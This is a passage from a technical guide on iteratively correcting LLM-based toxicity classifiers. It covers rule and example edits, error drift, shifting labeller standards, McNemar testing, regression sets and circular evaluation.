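In another example, the rewrite replaced the task. The original prompt asked whether a message was a jailbreak, and the model missed a jailbreak that requested a list of child grooming techniques for a school project. The model attributed the mistake to the prompt's overly narrow focus on jailbreaks and rewrote it to ask whether a message was related to child grooming.

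Testing on a broad sample should eliminate that prompt, since most jailbreaks have nothing to do with grooming. But the test only works if the labelled texts are varied. If nearly all the comments in a forum's hard pool contain quoted slurs, a prompt about quotation alone could score very well and then miss ordinary threats. ProTeGi therefore needs a mixture of hard and ordinary comments, even if only the hard ones produce useful reasons.

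### Letting a person steer

An automatic method optimises the prompt to match the labels, but doesn't let users choose which mistakes matter most. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) designed *Promptimizer* to give users that choice. It divides the prompt into an overall description, rules for what to catch, rules for what to leave alone, and four examples. The model classifies every comment five times, and Promptimizer uses the majority result. The user labels the comments with split votes.

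A model first writes a possible explanation for each mistake, and software groups the mistakes with similar explanations. For each group, the model then proposes edits to the prompt, but it may only add or change a rule. The software tests the proposals on the labelled comments and shows the user the best ones to choose from. Users can also pick a single mistake and correct the model's explanation of it, for instance by writing that the neighbour comment is harmless because its author is mocking the neighbour.

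Limiting the edits makes each change easier to check. After three rounds of the automatic method, one participant's prompt was a block of text. The software had mostly added examples. *Promptimizer*'s version was a description followed by three rules.

Wang and colleagues compared *Promptimizer* with an adapted version of ProTeGi in a study of 16 students. Eight built a filter for political hate speech, and the other eight built one for comments about food and culture. Each participant labelled 20 comments to set up the filter, 80 to find mistakes and 100 to test it. Both methods then had three rounds to improve the same initial filter.

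In the published results, average F1 rose from 0.710 to 0.756 with *Promptimizer* and to 0.749 with the automatic method. These can't be ordinary F1 scores, because average recall before the improvements was 0.507, and F1 can't average more than 0.67 at that recall. The F1 and accuracy columns are probably swapped. If so, F1 rose from 0.570 to 0.638 with *Promptimizer* and to 0.630 with the automatic method. Either way, the two methods performed about equally well.

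All 16 participants nevertheless preferred to steer the edits themselves, though they found it mentally demanding. Some liked correcting one mistake at a time because they could predict the effect. Others preferred correcting grouped mistakes, especially when there were many. Participants also thought their own edits had improved the filter more than the automatic edits had. Wang and colleagues caution that a few memorable comments, or the effort participants put in, may have influenced this impression.

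The test may also have missed some real improvements. One participant decided during the edits that some comments labelled "catch" should have been left alone. Steering let this person act on that change of mind, while the automatic method kept following the old labels. But participants had labelled the test comments before making any edits, so a filter that matched their new standards could score lower.

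In a second study, ten YouTube creators used *Promptimizer* on their own channels for three weeks. They made 41 filters, 23 of them for moderation, and six of the ten were interested in continuing. The study didn't measure accuracy, but it found mistakes that rewording the prompt could not fix. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught two users insulting each other rather than her, because it had no access to the thread.

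*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which concerns a different labelling task, compares three other ways experts can contribute: editing a model's proposed revisions, answering its questions about unclear points, or labelling texts and explaining their labels. For a forum, answering questions probably takes the least work, since a moderator can say in one sentence whether quoting a slur is acceptable.

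### Comparing mistakes with similar successes

ProTeGi gives the model only errors, so the model can easily write a rule that is too broad. From the neighbour comment alone, it might write a rule that anything inside quotation marks is harmless. Ke and colleagues try to prevent this by pairing every error with two similar texts that the classifier got right, then asking a model what distinguishes them.

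For the neighbour comment, the two successes might be the variants ending in "Smart man", which the classifier correctly flagged as toxic, and "I've stopped talking to him", which it correctly left unflagged. All three comments quote the same slur, so the quotation alone can't determine the label. The useful rule is that the label depends on the commenter's attitude to the quoted words.

The software merges similar rules and discards any that arose from only one error. It also changes the classifier so that three copies of the model, each with its own prompt, label a text and give reasons. A fourth copy reads the reasons and chooses the final label. When that label is wrong, another model call identifies which copy caused the error, and the software rewrites that copy's prompt using the error, a similar text that was labelled correctly, and the relevant rule. It keeps the rewrites only if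 results on the current batch improve.

Ke and colleagues tested the method on the seven labelling tasks described earlier, none of which concerns toxicity. They used 200 items per task for training and 1,000 for testing. The method averaged 74.7% accuracy, against 70.2% for the strongest rival. On four text tasks, leaving out the similar successes lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 69.5%, which is good evidence that the comparison itself helps. The method also seems to memorise less. On a billing task, the rival scored higher on the training items (98.5% against 96.5%) but lower on the test items (90.5% against 92.6%).

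The benefit for toxicity may be smaller. Most of the tasks had between 3 and 31 possible answers, and the system improved greatly on some of them. On the only task with two answers, which asked about medical privacy, accuracy rose only from 92.8% without optimisation to 93.5%, while people scored 93.9%. The rival method slightly lowered accuracy on that task. Optimisation cost about $100 per text task, so an operator with a simple toxic-or-harmless question may prefer to use paired examples without the rest of the system.

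### Checking exceptions first

Rules can also conflict. If one rule marks slurs as toxic and another marks quotations as harmless, the neighbour comment matches both. LEDGER, the method in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, resolves such conflicts by ordering the rules. It leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a short list of rules learned from errors. For each section of the policy, the model checks the exceptions first and looks for violations only if no exception applies. If no rule applies, the model applies the policy itself.

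Every rule also states when it does not apply. The forum's version might look like this:

- **Exception:** The author quotes a slur to report or condemn it. Do not apply this if the author endorses the quotation.
- **Violation:** The author uses a slur against a person or group. Do not apply this if members of the group are using a reclaimed slur among themselves.

The classifier must name the rule behind each verdict, so the software can count how many errors each rule fixes and how many it causes. The software freezes rules that work well, has a model rewrite the weaker ones, and deletes rules the classifier never uses. A later version of the rule list replaces the current one only if it scores better. The score penalizes flagging too many harmless posts about protected groups and doing worse on any single category.

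The paper's main experiments compare LEDGER only with the policy on its own, so they don't show how it ranks against other optimisers. Adding ten rules, which Gemini 4 Argon wrote from 480 labelled posts, raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's macro F1 on HateXplain from 0.589 to 0.684. Among posts that mentioned a protected group without being hateful, the share wrongly labelled as hate speech fell from 41% to 17%. The rules also helped models that weren't used in the optimisation, raising macro F1 from 0.583 to 0.650 for Gemma 4 and from 0.529 to 0.679 for GLM-5.2. This suggests that the rules describe the labels in general and don't just correct errors specific to one model.

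The same method improved results less on Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts that often express prejudice indirectly. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.737, but with only 350 test posts, the two confidence intervals overlap considerably. Since annotators disagreed about nearly half of HateXplain's training posts, some of the rules learned there may reflect the chance outcomes of close votes. An operator should read each proposed rule and reject any the forum wouldn't defend to its users.

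### Using hard cases as examples

An operator can also put a labelled hard case straight into the prompt as a few-shot example. The examples can stay the same for every comment, or software can retrieve the labelled comments closest in meaning to the one being judged.

*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026) compared these options on HateCheck with three small models. The table shows macro F1 for prompts without a definition of hate speech. Every set of examples was half hateful and half harmless.

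| Examples in the prompt | Gemma-2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fixed, chosen at random | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fixed, chosen for variety | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Retrieved by similarity | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Retrieved examples did much better than fixed ones, but HateCheck makes retrieval unusually easy. Its creators generated most of the sentences from templates, so the closest match to "I hate immigrants" may be the same sentence about another group, with its correct label. Bateni warns about this overlap. People on real forums rarely write such similar sentences, except when they copy slogans or spam.

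Adding a definition to the retrieved examples slightly lowered the scores of all three models. Without examples, HateCheck's definition raised Gemma-2's score from 0.75 to 0.83 but made almost no difference to the other two. A definition may be redundant when close examples already show where the boundary is.

Retrieval can also make results worse. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested it on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, using Bluesky's full range of moderation labels, which include sexual content and self-harm as well as threats and intolerance. The researchers compared random examples, typical examples of each violation, and the examples most similar to the post. Typical examples worked best for most models. Similar ones did much worse because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude.

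The difference probably comes from the balance of examples. Bateni retrieved equal numbers of similar hateful and harmless texts. The Bluesky prompt contained the ten most similar posts for each type of violation but only ten safe posts, which came from the accounts of established organisations. A harmless joke would therefore appear next to dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had moderated and hardly any that it had allowed. An operator who retrieves examples should include both toxic and harmless ones, and the hard pool is a good source because it contains harmless comments that look toxic.

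Even the typical examples had drawbacks. Compared with the full written policy, they raised Gemma 4's recall from 0.67 to 0.92 but lowered its precision from 0.42 to 0.31. They also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and multiplied the cost of using Gemini 3.5 by 2.7. Many of the Bluesky examples contained images, so the extra cost should be lower on a text-only forum. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so small differences in these scores mean little.

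### When an example works better than a rule

A rule is usually better than an example when somebody can state the reason for the correction. "Quoting a slur to condemn it is not toxic" takes one line and covers thousands of comments, while an example of such a quotation doesn't show whether the verdict depended on the quotation marks, the sarcasm or the mention of a neighbour. The Bluesky experiment supports using rules, since adding detailed rules and exceptions to the labels roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Long lists can contain many unused rules, though. When Gemma 4 had to cite the rules behind its decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, it cited only half of the policy's 177 rules.

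Examples are more useful when people can recognise something but struggle to define it. A forum's regulars may know that a certain compliment is an insult without being able to describe its tone. An example can also show how a vague word such as "hostile" applies. If the operator can explain the verdict, adding a short reason to the example can show the model which feature decided the label. Two similar comments with opposite labels, such as the neighbour comment and its "Smart man" variant, are more informative than either one alone.

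Learned rules and retrieved examples can work together. When Ke and colleagues removed the rules, average accuracy on four text tasks fell by 3.7 points. Removing the examples lowered it by 2.2 points. The examples helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart. On billing questions, where the rules were clear-cut, accuracy was slightly higher without the examples.

Software can retrieve rules as well as examples, so that a long guideline doesn't have to fit into every prompt. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation model that classified the phrase "Korean stick" as a general insult. Given a retrieved rule that separated general insults from those aimed at a protected group, it labelled the phrase as discrimination. In another case, the model classified the question "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" as harmless until it received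 a rule that rhetorical questions in defence of banned subjects count as a risk. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and gives no figures for how often retrieval helps. Many people would consider the question about drugs a fair one to ask, so the second case also shows that a retrieved rule can make the classifier follow the policy more closely whether or not the policy is sensible.

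## Why can corrections create new errors?

A correction to the prompt applies to every comment on the forum, including many that the operator wasn't thinking about. The classifier may then misjudge some comments it used to judge correctly. This is called error drift, and it can go unnoticed if the total number of errors falls.

New errors can have causes other than the new wording. The labellers' standards, the underlying model and the way users write can all change between rounds, and any of these changes can turn an old correction into a mistake.

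### Rules that reach too far

Suppose the forum has adopted its rule that quoting a slur to report or condemn it is not toxic. Another user then writes:

> Just reporting what everyone thinks: "[slur]s ruin everything."

The old prompt would have flagged this comment. With the new one, the model may take the word "reporting" at face value and let the comment through. The correction that Gligorić and colleagues made for counterspeech similarly caused GPT-4 to miss slightly more real hate speech.

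Adding an exception to a prompt can change verdicts on unrelated comments, unlike in ordinary software, where an exception applies only to inputs that meet its condition. The model has to judge whether a comment meets the condition, and the new sentence can also change how strictly the model applies the rest of the guideline.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted such changes on five tasks, none of them about toxicity. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts of two smaller models over up to three rounds. On one task, deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the 25 examples used to choose the prompt. On 49 new examples, the chosen prompt corrected seven of the original prompt's errors but introduced six new ones, a net gain of one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's new prompt corrected eight errors and introduced nine. In five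 of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of answers that changed was at least five times the net change in correct answers.

### Rules that pile up

Each new rule can also conflict with an older one. Suppose the operator adds a rule that swearing between friends is not toxic and, three rounds later, after some bullying, adds another that calling a user stupid is toxic. The message "Happy birthday, you stupid bastard!" then matches both. Putting the rules in a fixed order, as LEDGER does, gives the model a way to choose between them, but the operator still has to notice the conflict and decide which rule should take priority.

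*HERO* (2026) provides some evidence that adding narrow rules becomes less effective as they accumulate. It compares methods for improving prompts that write computer programs, using the ratio of programs fixed to programs broken. One method, ACE, adds a short piece of advice for each case it learns from. It fixed more programs than it broke at first, but its cumulative ratio fell towards one over successive rounds. Methods that revised the prompt more broadly kept a better ratio. This suggests that an operator should sometimes replace several narrow rules with one general rule, and test the result as carefully as any other edit.

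The same experiments support showing the model its successes as well as its failures. With both, *HERO*'s own method fixed 2.23 programs for each one it broke, compared with 1.91 when the model was shown only failures.

### Labellers whose standards move

A labeller who has spent the morning reading threats may find "you're a clown" mild and mark it harmless, even though they marked similar comments toxic the week before. If the operator relaxes the rule on insults to fit the new label, the classifier will start to misclassify last week's comments.

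In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for such changes in people's standards. They observed nine practitioners who build software with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to design automatic checks on a model's outputs. These outputs were usually lists of the well-known entities, such as people and companies, mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool selected the checks that best matched their marks.

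The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with previous grades.

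If labellers change their standards without revisiting old labels, the operator will correct the prompt towards two standards at once. If they stick to a standard they no longer believe in, their labels will be consistent, but the operator won't see from them that the guideline has a problem. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never fully settle, because people adapt them to whatever outputs they see. Their study had only nine participants and short sessions, so it can't show whether the criteria would have settled eventually.

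Changing one's criteria also may not improve them. People may be learning what matters, or they may be fitting their standards to the few examples they have seen. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* with five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers after reading only the question, then revised them after reading three answers.

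Some revisions to the criteria look like learning. For example, one dietitian added a criterion to exclude diets she considered harmful after reading an answer that recommended them. Other revisions look more like fitting the criteria to the answers people happened to see. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Experts, ordinary users and language models also converged on features that happened to be in the answers, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine criteria drift, but they didn't test whether the revised criteria led to better judgements. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output.

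A forum could do the same by having its moderators write the guideline before they look at the hard pool. It could then give two groups of labellers different batches of hard cases. If both groups ask for a rule about quotation, the guideline probably has a gap. If only one group does, the request may reflect a few unusual comments.

People's standards can also shift over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only models that had stayed the same throughout. For 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, voters rated both answers as bad in 15.5% of votes in 2023 and 23.3% in 2024. This share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. The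 rate at which voters preferred the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. Asking labellers which of two comments is worse may therefore give steadier answers than asking whether each is toxic.

A shift like this can look like progress. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers adjusted a model to match people's ratings of research ideas, then used it to select new ideas. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But their rating of an unchanged, human-written idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, which more than accounted for the gain. Neither study concerns toxicity, so they don't show whether toxicity labellers will become stricter or more lenient.

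### Models that change

A correction that suits one model can cause errors in its replacement. For example, an operator may have told an overly strict model to give users the benefit of the doubt. If the provider replaces that model with a more lenient one, the same instruction could make the classifier fail to flag real insults.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested this on toxicity detection in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They ran four prompts on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, using 1,000 general internet comments and 174 GitHub discussions. These models are now very old, but providers still replace models.

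When OpenAI announced the retirement of text-davinci-003, users had to move to another model, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. On the general comments, the prompt with a detailed description of toxicity was 93.8% accurate with the old model and 73.3% with the new one. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so at least 226 of the new model's 267 errors with this prompt were non-toxic comments flagged as toxic. Accuracy with the two-example prompt fell less, from 93.3% to 82.0%, and was now the highest of the four, so the best prompt for one model may not be the best for its replacement.

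Across all the model changes, 10.9% of verdicts went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these cases, the model gave the same verdict all 20 times Ma and colleagues repeated the prompt, so looking for split votes would have missed most of the new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, reached a similar conclusion with newer open-weight models on general knowledge, maths and programming questions. The old model's low confidence only partly explained which correct answers the new one would get wrong, and no other warning sign worked best for every task.

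### Users who change how they write

A correction that used to prevent errors can start causing them when people change the words they use, even if the prompt and the model stay the same. Suppose a classifier used to flag complaints about printers and buses, so a correction was added saying that insults aimed at objects are harmless. If people who can no longer post a slur then start calling the same group "teapots", the correction leads the classifier to allow "Teapots should be banned from this town".

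An insult may also turn into an affectionate nickname, and a rule that once caught abuse will then remove friendly comments. Retraining on hard cases may not help, since the classifiers that Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested were worse at newly coined words after four rounds than after one.

### Counting fixed and broken verdicts

The operator can measure the effect of an edit by running the old and new prompts on the same labelled comments and comparing the verdicts one by one. Suppose the new prompt reduces errors from 100 to 80 on 1,000 comments.

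| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old prompt wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new prompt fixed 50 verdicts and broke 30. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such a difference could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 920 comments on which both prompts were right or both were wrong, because they can't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally accurate, each of the other 80 comments would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test statistic is

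(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = (50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 400 ÷ 80 = 5.0

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the new prompt is probably better overall. Treating the 10% and 8% error rates as if they came from separate sets of comments would give p ≈ 0.12 and could hide the improvement.

Very different changes in the verdicts can produce the same net reduction of 20 errors. If the new prompt had fixed 20 verdicts and broken none, the statistic would be 20, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it had fixed all 100 old errors and made 80 new ones, the statistic would be 2.2 (p ≈ 0.14), and all 80 remaining errors would be on comments that the old prompt had judged correctly.

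Some results change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 examples, and one result changed even at temperature zero. With an edited prompt for the same task and model, ten results changed. An operator can run the old prompt twice to estimate how many results change without an edit.

Formatting failures can also look like bad judgement. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), automatic prompt improvement seemed to make a model break a rule about citing sources in 1,110 new cases. In 98.4% of them, software could not find an answer in the required format. If a forum's software treats unreadable answers as "harmless", a classifier's cut-off reply to an insulting post would look like a missed insult. Fixing the output would solve this, but adding a rule about insults could do harm.

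### When the new errors fall on one group

McNemar's test treats all errors alike, so it doesn't show whom they affect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comments are in a dialect that uses a certain word as a greeting. Outsiders use the word as an insult, and the operator has added a rule that it is always toxic. All 30 new errors are on comments in the dialect, and all 50 fixes are on other comments.

| | Comments | Errors with old prompt | Fixed | Broken | Errors with new prompt |
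|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 100 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Other | 900 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Before the edit, the error rate was 10% for both groups. Now it is 40% for comments in the dialect and 4.4% for the rest. The overall error rate is still significantly lower, but people who write in the dialect have 30 more harmless comments flagged for every 100 they post, and could reasonably conclude that they aren't welcome on the forum.

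Real errors can cluster too, though usually less neatly. When Ma and colleagues switched models on the GitHub discussions, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the collection. Toxicity about politics accounted for 25.7% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of those that only the new models got wrong.

The operator should count fixed and broken verdicts separately for each dialect, targeted group and topic. Small groups need extra comments in the test because an exact McNemar's test needs at least six changed verdicts to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, even if all the changes go in the same direction. Checking 20 groups at that threshold will produce about one false alarm on average if nothing has changed. So it makes sense to read the comments with broken verdicts in any group that looks worse before deciding whether to reject the edit.

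### Finding the cause

If the error rate rises, the operator can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The new rule | Old and new prompts, on the same model and comments |
| The new model | Old and new models, with the same prompt and comments |
| The labellers' standards | Old and new labels for the same comments, from the same people |
| Users' language | Old and recent comments, with the same prompt, model and labellers |

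To compare the labels fairly, the operator can mix a few old comments into each new batch and hide their previous labels. If the labels change but the guideline hasn't, the labellers' standards have probably shifted. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift in votes on one model by subtracting the drift in votes on other unchanged models. This reduced the measured rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A forum with only a few repeated comments could detect a large shift but probably couldn't correct for it as precisely.

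### Protecting verdicts that were already right

A regression set is a collection of comments that the operator tests again after every change. The name comes from software testing, where a regression is something that used to work and no longer does. The set should contain comments that people agree on and that the classifier already gets right, including easy ones such as direct threats and ordinary greetings. A hard pool is a poor substitute because it contains few of the correct verdicts that a change could reverse.

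In the example, the new prompt misclassified 30 of the 900 comments that the old prompt had classified correctly. A regression set of 100 comments chosen at random from those 900 would include at least one of the 30 about 97% of the time, but a set with no comments in the dialect would include none of them.

Ma and colleagues recommend limiting how far results may fall for each type of comment. They argue against treating every changed verdict as a failed test, because too many verdicts change whenever a model changes. An operator could still require that a few verdicts never change, such as those on explicit death threats.

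An automatic optimiser can also use the list of broken cases. When Mitra and Mahmud showed GPT-5 which answers its last edit had fixed or broken, its next edits changed an average of 3.1 out of 25 answers per round, compared with 5.2 without this information. Accuracy on new examples fell by over five points either way, so smaller changes alone did not improve the prompt.

When the guideline changes, the labels in the regression set have to be updated to match. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 test comments quote slurs in order to condemn them, and people labelled them toxic before the forum adopted its rule about quotation. The old prompt flags all 12 and the new one allows them. With the outdated labels, they count as 12 of the 30 broken verdicts. After relabelling, they count as fixes, so the real result is 62 fixed and 18 broken. An operator who skipped the relabelling might undo a correct change.

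Numbering the guideline's versions makes outdated labels easier to find. Each label should have a date and a guideline version, and each test result should also record the prompt and the exact model. After changing a rule, the operator can search for old comments that it might affect and have people relabel them. Comments on which the old and new prompts disagree are a good place to start, but relabelling only those would miss cases that both prompts now get wrong.

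If a change does more harm than good, the operator can roll back to the previous prompt. This undoes a bad rule, but it can't bring back a model the provider has withdrawn. An operator who runs an open-weight model can keep the old version. Sheng and Lu suggest using both versions and sending the old one the cases that the new one seems likely to get wrong, although they present this only as a proof of concept. Rolling back doesn't help when users have changed their language, because the old prompt is even less likely to cover the new words.

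### Growing the test set with the prompt

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool that adds to the test set every time the user corrects the prompt. A language model generates comments that the current prompt may handle badly. When the user marks a verdict wrong and gives a reason, the model generates three similar comments for the user to label, then suggests a change to the prompt. The tool adds all the labelled comments to the test set and shows the old and new prompts' answers side by side. The user can return to any earlier version.

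Sixteen university students in South Korea tried the tool. Each wrote two moderation prompts, one for a campus forum and one for a restaurant review site, using the full tool for one and a simpler version for the other. The simpler version also had a test set and a prompt history, but students had to think of test comments and edits themselves. They had up to ten minutes for each prompt, then labelled 20 real posts they hadn't seen. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave using that student's prompts.

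| | Simpler version | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on the 20 posts | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Average comments in the test set | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of test comments that exposed an error | 27% | 52% |
| Average words in the prompt | 81 | 111 |
| Prompts that included concrete examples | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The difference in F1 was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). The students wrote roughly four versions of the prompt in both conditions. Because they labelled the 20 posts after finishing each prompt, the score reflects their final standards, including any changes they made while writing it.

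The study is good evidence that the tool as a whole helped, but it can't show how much the growing test set contributed, because the full tool also suggested edits and wrote the test comments. Lee and Kahng didn't report how many correct verdicts each edit broke, so the higher F1 doesn't prove that the tool reduced error drift. A test set built from a classifier's failures is also unsuitable for estimating its overall accuracy, so the 20 separate posts are important for that purpose.

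In a simulation with eight rounds, rule-based programs replaced users. Accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.52 after the first round and peaked at 0.59 after the seventh. ProTeGi peaked sooner, after about three rounds. The programs' criteria never changed, so criteria drift can't explain why progress slowed. Lee and Kahng think the remaining errors were mostly close to subtle boundaries in the policy.

The tool doesn't resolve conflicts between rules, and its test set keeps growing. One student wanted to hide the comments whose verdicts never changed. That is reasonable, but the software should keep testing them because they would reveal a newly broken verdict.

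## When is the evaluation circular?

An evaluation is circular when the test and the classifier depend on each other. In a refinement loop, this can happen in four ways:

- The test consists of comments that the old prompt got wrong.
- The operator uses one test set to choose among many prompts, then reports the winner's score on it.
- Labellers see the model's answer before giving their own.
- A related model supplies the labels.

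### Testing on the old prompt's mistakes

Suppose the operator builds a test set from 100 comments that the old prompt misjudged. The old prompt scores 0% on it by construction, so no new prompt can do worse. A prompt that reversed all the old verdicts would score 100%, but on the forum described earlier, where the classifier is 94.9% accurate, it would be right only 5.1% of the time. Even the old prompt can seem to improve on a second run, without any edit. If it judges 40 of the 100 comments correctly half the time and always misjudges the other 60, it will score about 20%.

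Most hard pools are less extreme, because they also contain split votes and disputed comments, some of which the old prompt classifies correctly. They can still mislead. If hard cases make up 3% of the forum's traffic, a new prompt could be much more accurate on them but less accurate overall, because it does slightly worse on the other 97%.

| | Share of traffic | Accuracy of old prompt | Accuracy of new prompt | Change in errors per 100,000 comments |
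|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 3% | 60% | 85% | −750 |
| Other comments | 97% | 96% | 95% | +970 |
| All comments | 100% | 94.9% | 94.7% | +220 |

An operator who tests a new prompt only on the hard cases will see the error rate fall from 40% to 15%, and will deploy a prompt that makes more mistakes overall than the old one. Other comments outnumber the hard cases 32 to 1, so losing 0.8 points of accuracy on them is enough to cancel a 25-point gain on the hard cases. Such a small loss is easy to miss, because even a one-point fall in accuracy adds only two errors, on average, in a sample of 200 ordinary comments.

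### Tests built against one model

Researchers have studied this problem in benchmarks made harder by removing the questions that a particular model finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 different models to filter four datasets of language inference and common-sense questions, none about toxicity. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

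The filtered tests were harder for every model, but hardest for the model used in the filter. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. The filters tended to keep questions on which people had disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on the most doubtful labels. Tests built from a pool of hard cases can have the same weakness.

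Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why a model can't gain from helping to build such a test. Suppose a benchmark keeps only the questions that fewer than half of a panel of models answer correctly. One model's answer affects whether a question is kept only when the rest of the panel is on the borderline. In those cases, a wrong answer keeps the question in the test and a correct answer removes it, so the model's effect on the selection can lower its own score but never raise it.

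Li estimated the size of this penalty from stored results. On programming tasks, a model lost 4.1 points with a panel of eight and 0.4 with a panel of 96. On general-knowledge questions, it lost 6.5 points with a panel of eight and 1.0 with a panel of 64. An operator who collects only the old prompt's mistakes is in effect using a panel of one, which is why the old prompt scores zero.

Part of the penalty also applies to answers that weren't used in the vote. When panels of eight models voted using their answers to one prompt format, the members lost 1.2 points on another format. Models outside the panel lost 0.7 points if half the panel came from their family. A hard pool built from one model's mistakes is therefore probably unfair to that model even with a new prompt. A replacement from another company may score better on the pool without being more accurate on the forum.

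### What a hard test is good for

A good reply to these criticisms is that an ordinary test finds very few faults. If hard cases are 3% of traffic, 200 random comments will contain about six, too few to show what kinds of comment the classifier misjudges. Two prompts that differ greatly on hard cases could easily get the same score on such a test. Phang and colleagues also think deliberately hard tests are worth building, provided the examples are varied and still represent the task.

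If a classifier fails a hard test and the labels are right, it misjudged those comments, however unusual they are, and the operator can look for the cause. Passing is weaker evidence. It shows that a correction works on these comments and, if the operator held some of them out when making the correction, that it extends to similar ones. It can't show the classifier's error rate on the forum or that the new prompt is better overall.

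A test set of hard comments is fairer for comparing two new prompts on the same model, since neither prompt influenced which comments were chosen. Even then, the result applies only to comments like those in the test. For comments on which people disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes and scoring the model against the resulting soft labels.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

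A test set of random comments with careful human labels can also give an inflated score if the operator uses it to choose a prompt. Suppose the operator tests 50 prompts on the same 100 comments and picks the one with the highest score. All 50 are in fact 90% accurate. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in one prompt's score, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

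The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 3 points, the winner will appear about 2.25 × 3 = 6.7 points better than it is. (An exact calculation gives 6.1 points, because scores this close to 100% aren't quite normally distributed.) Its expected accuracy on new comments is still 90%.

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that it doesn't depend on training. It comes entirely from picking the highest score, since the model never learns the labels.

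The bias is smaller if the prompts make the same mistakes, as rewordings of one guideline often do. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the winner's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it falls from 6.7 points to 4.8 at ρ = 0.5 and to 3.0 at ρ = 0.8. A larger test set also reduces the advantage, to 2.1 points with 1,000 comments and independent errors.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in 20-round loops. Small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of examples. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' requests and solving maths problems. The final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate examples when the set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

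Such a loop can appear to make progress when it makes little or none. After the first round, at most 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, by starting it from the best program it had already found. With 16 examples, the reported gains were 25 points on both classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

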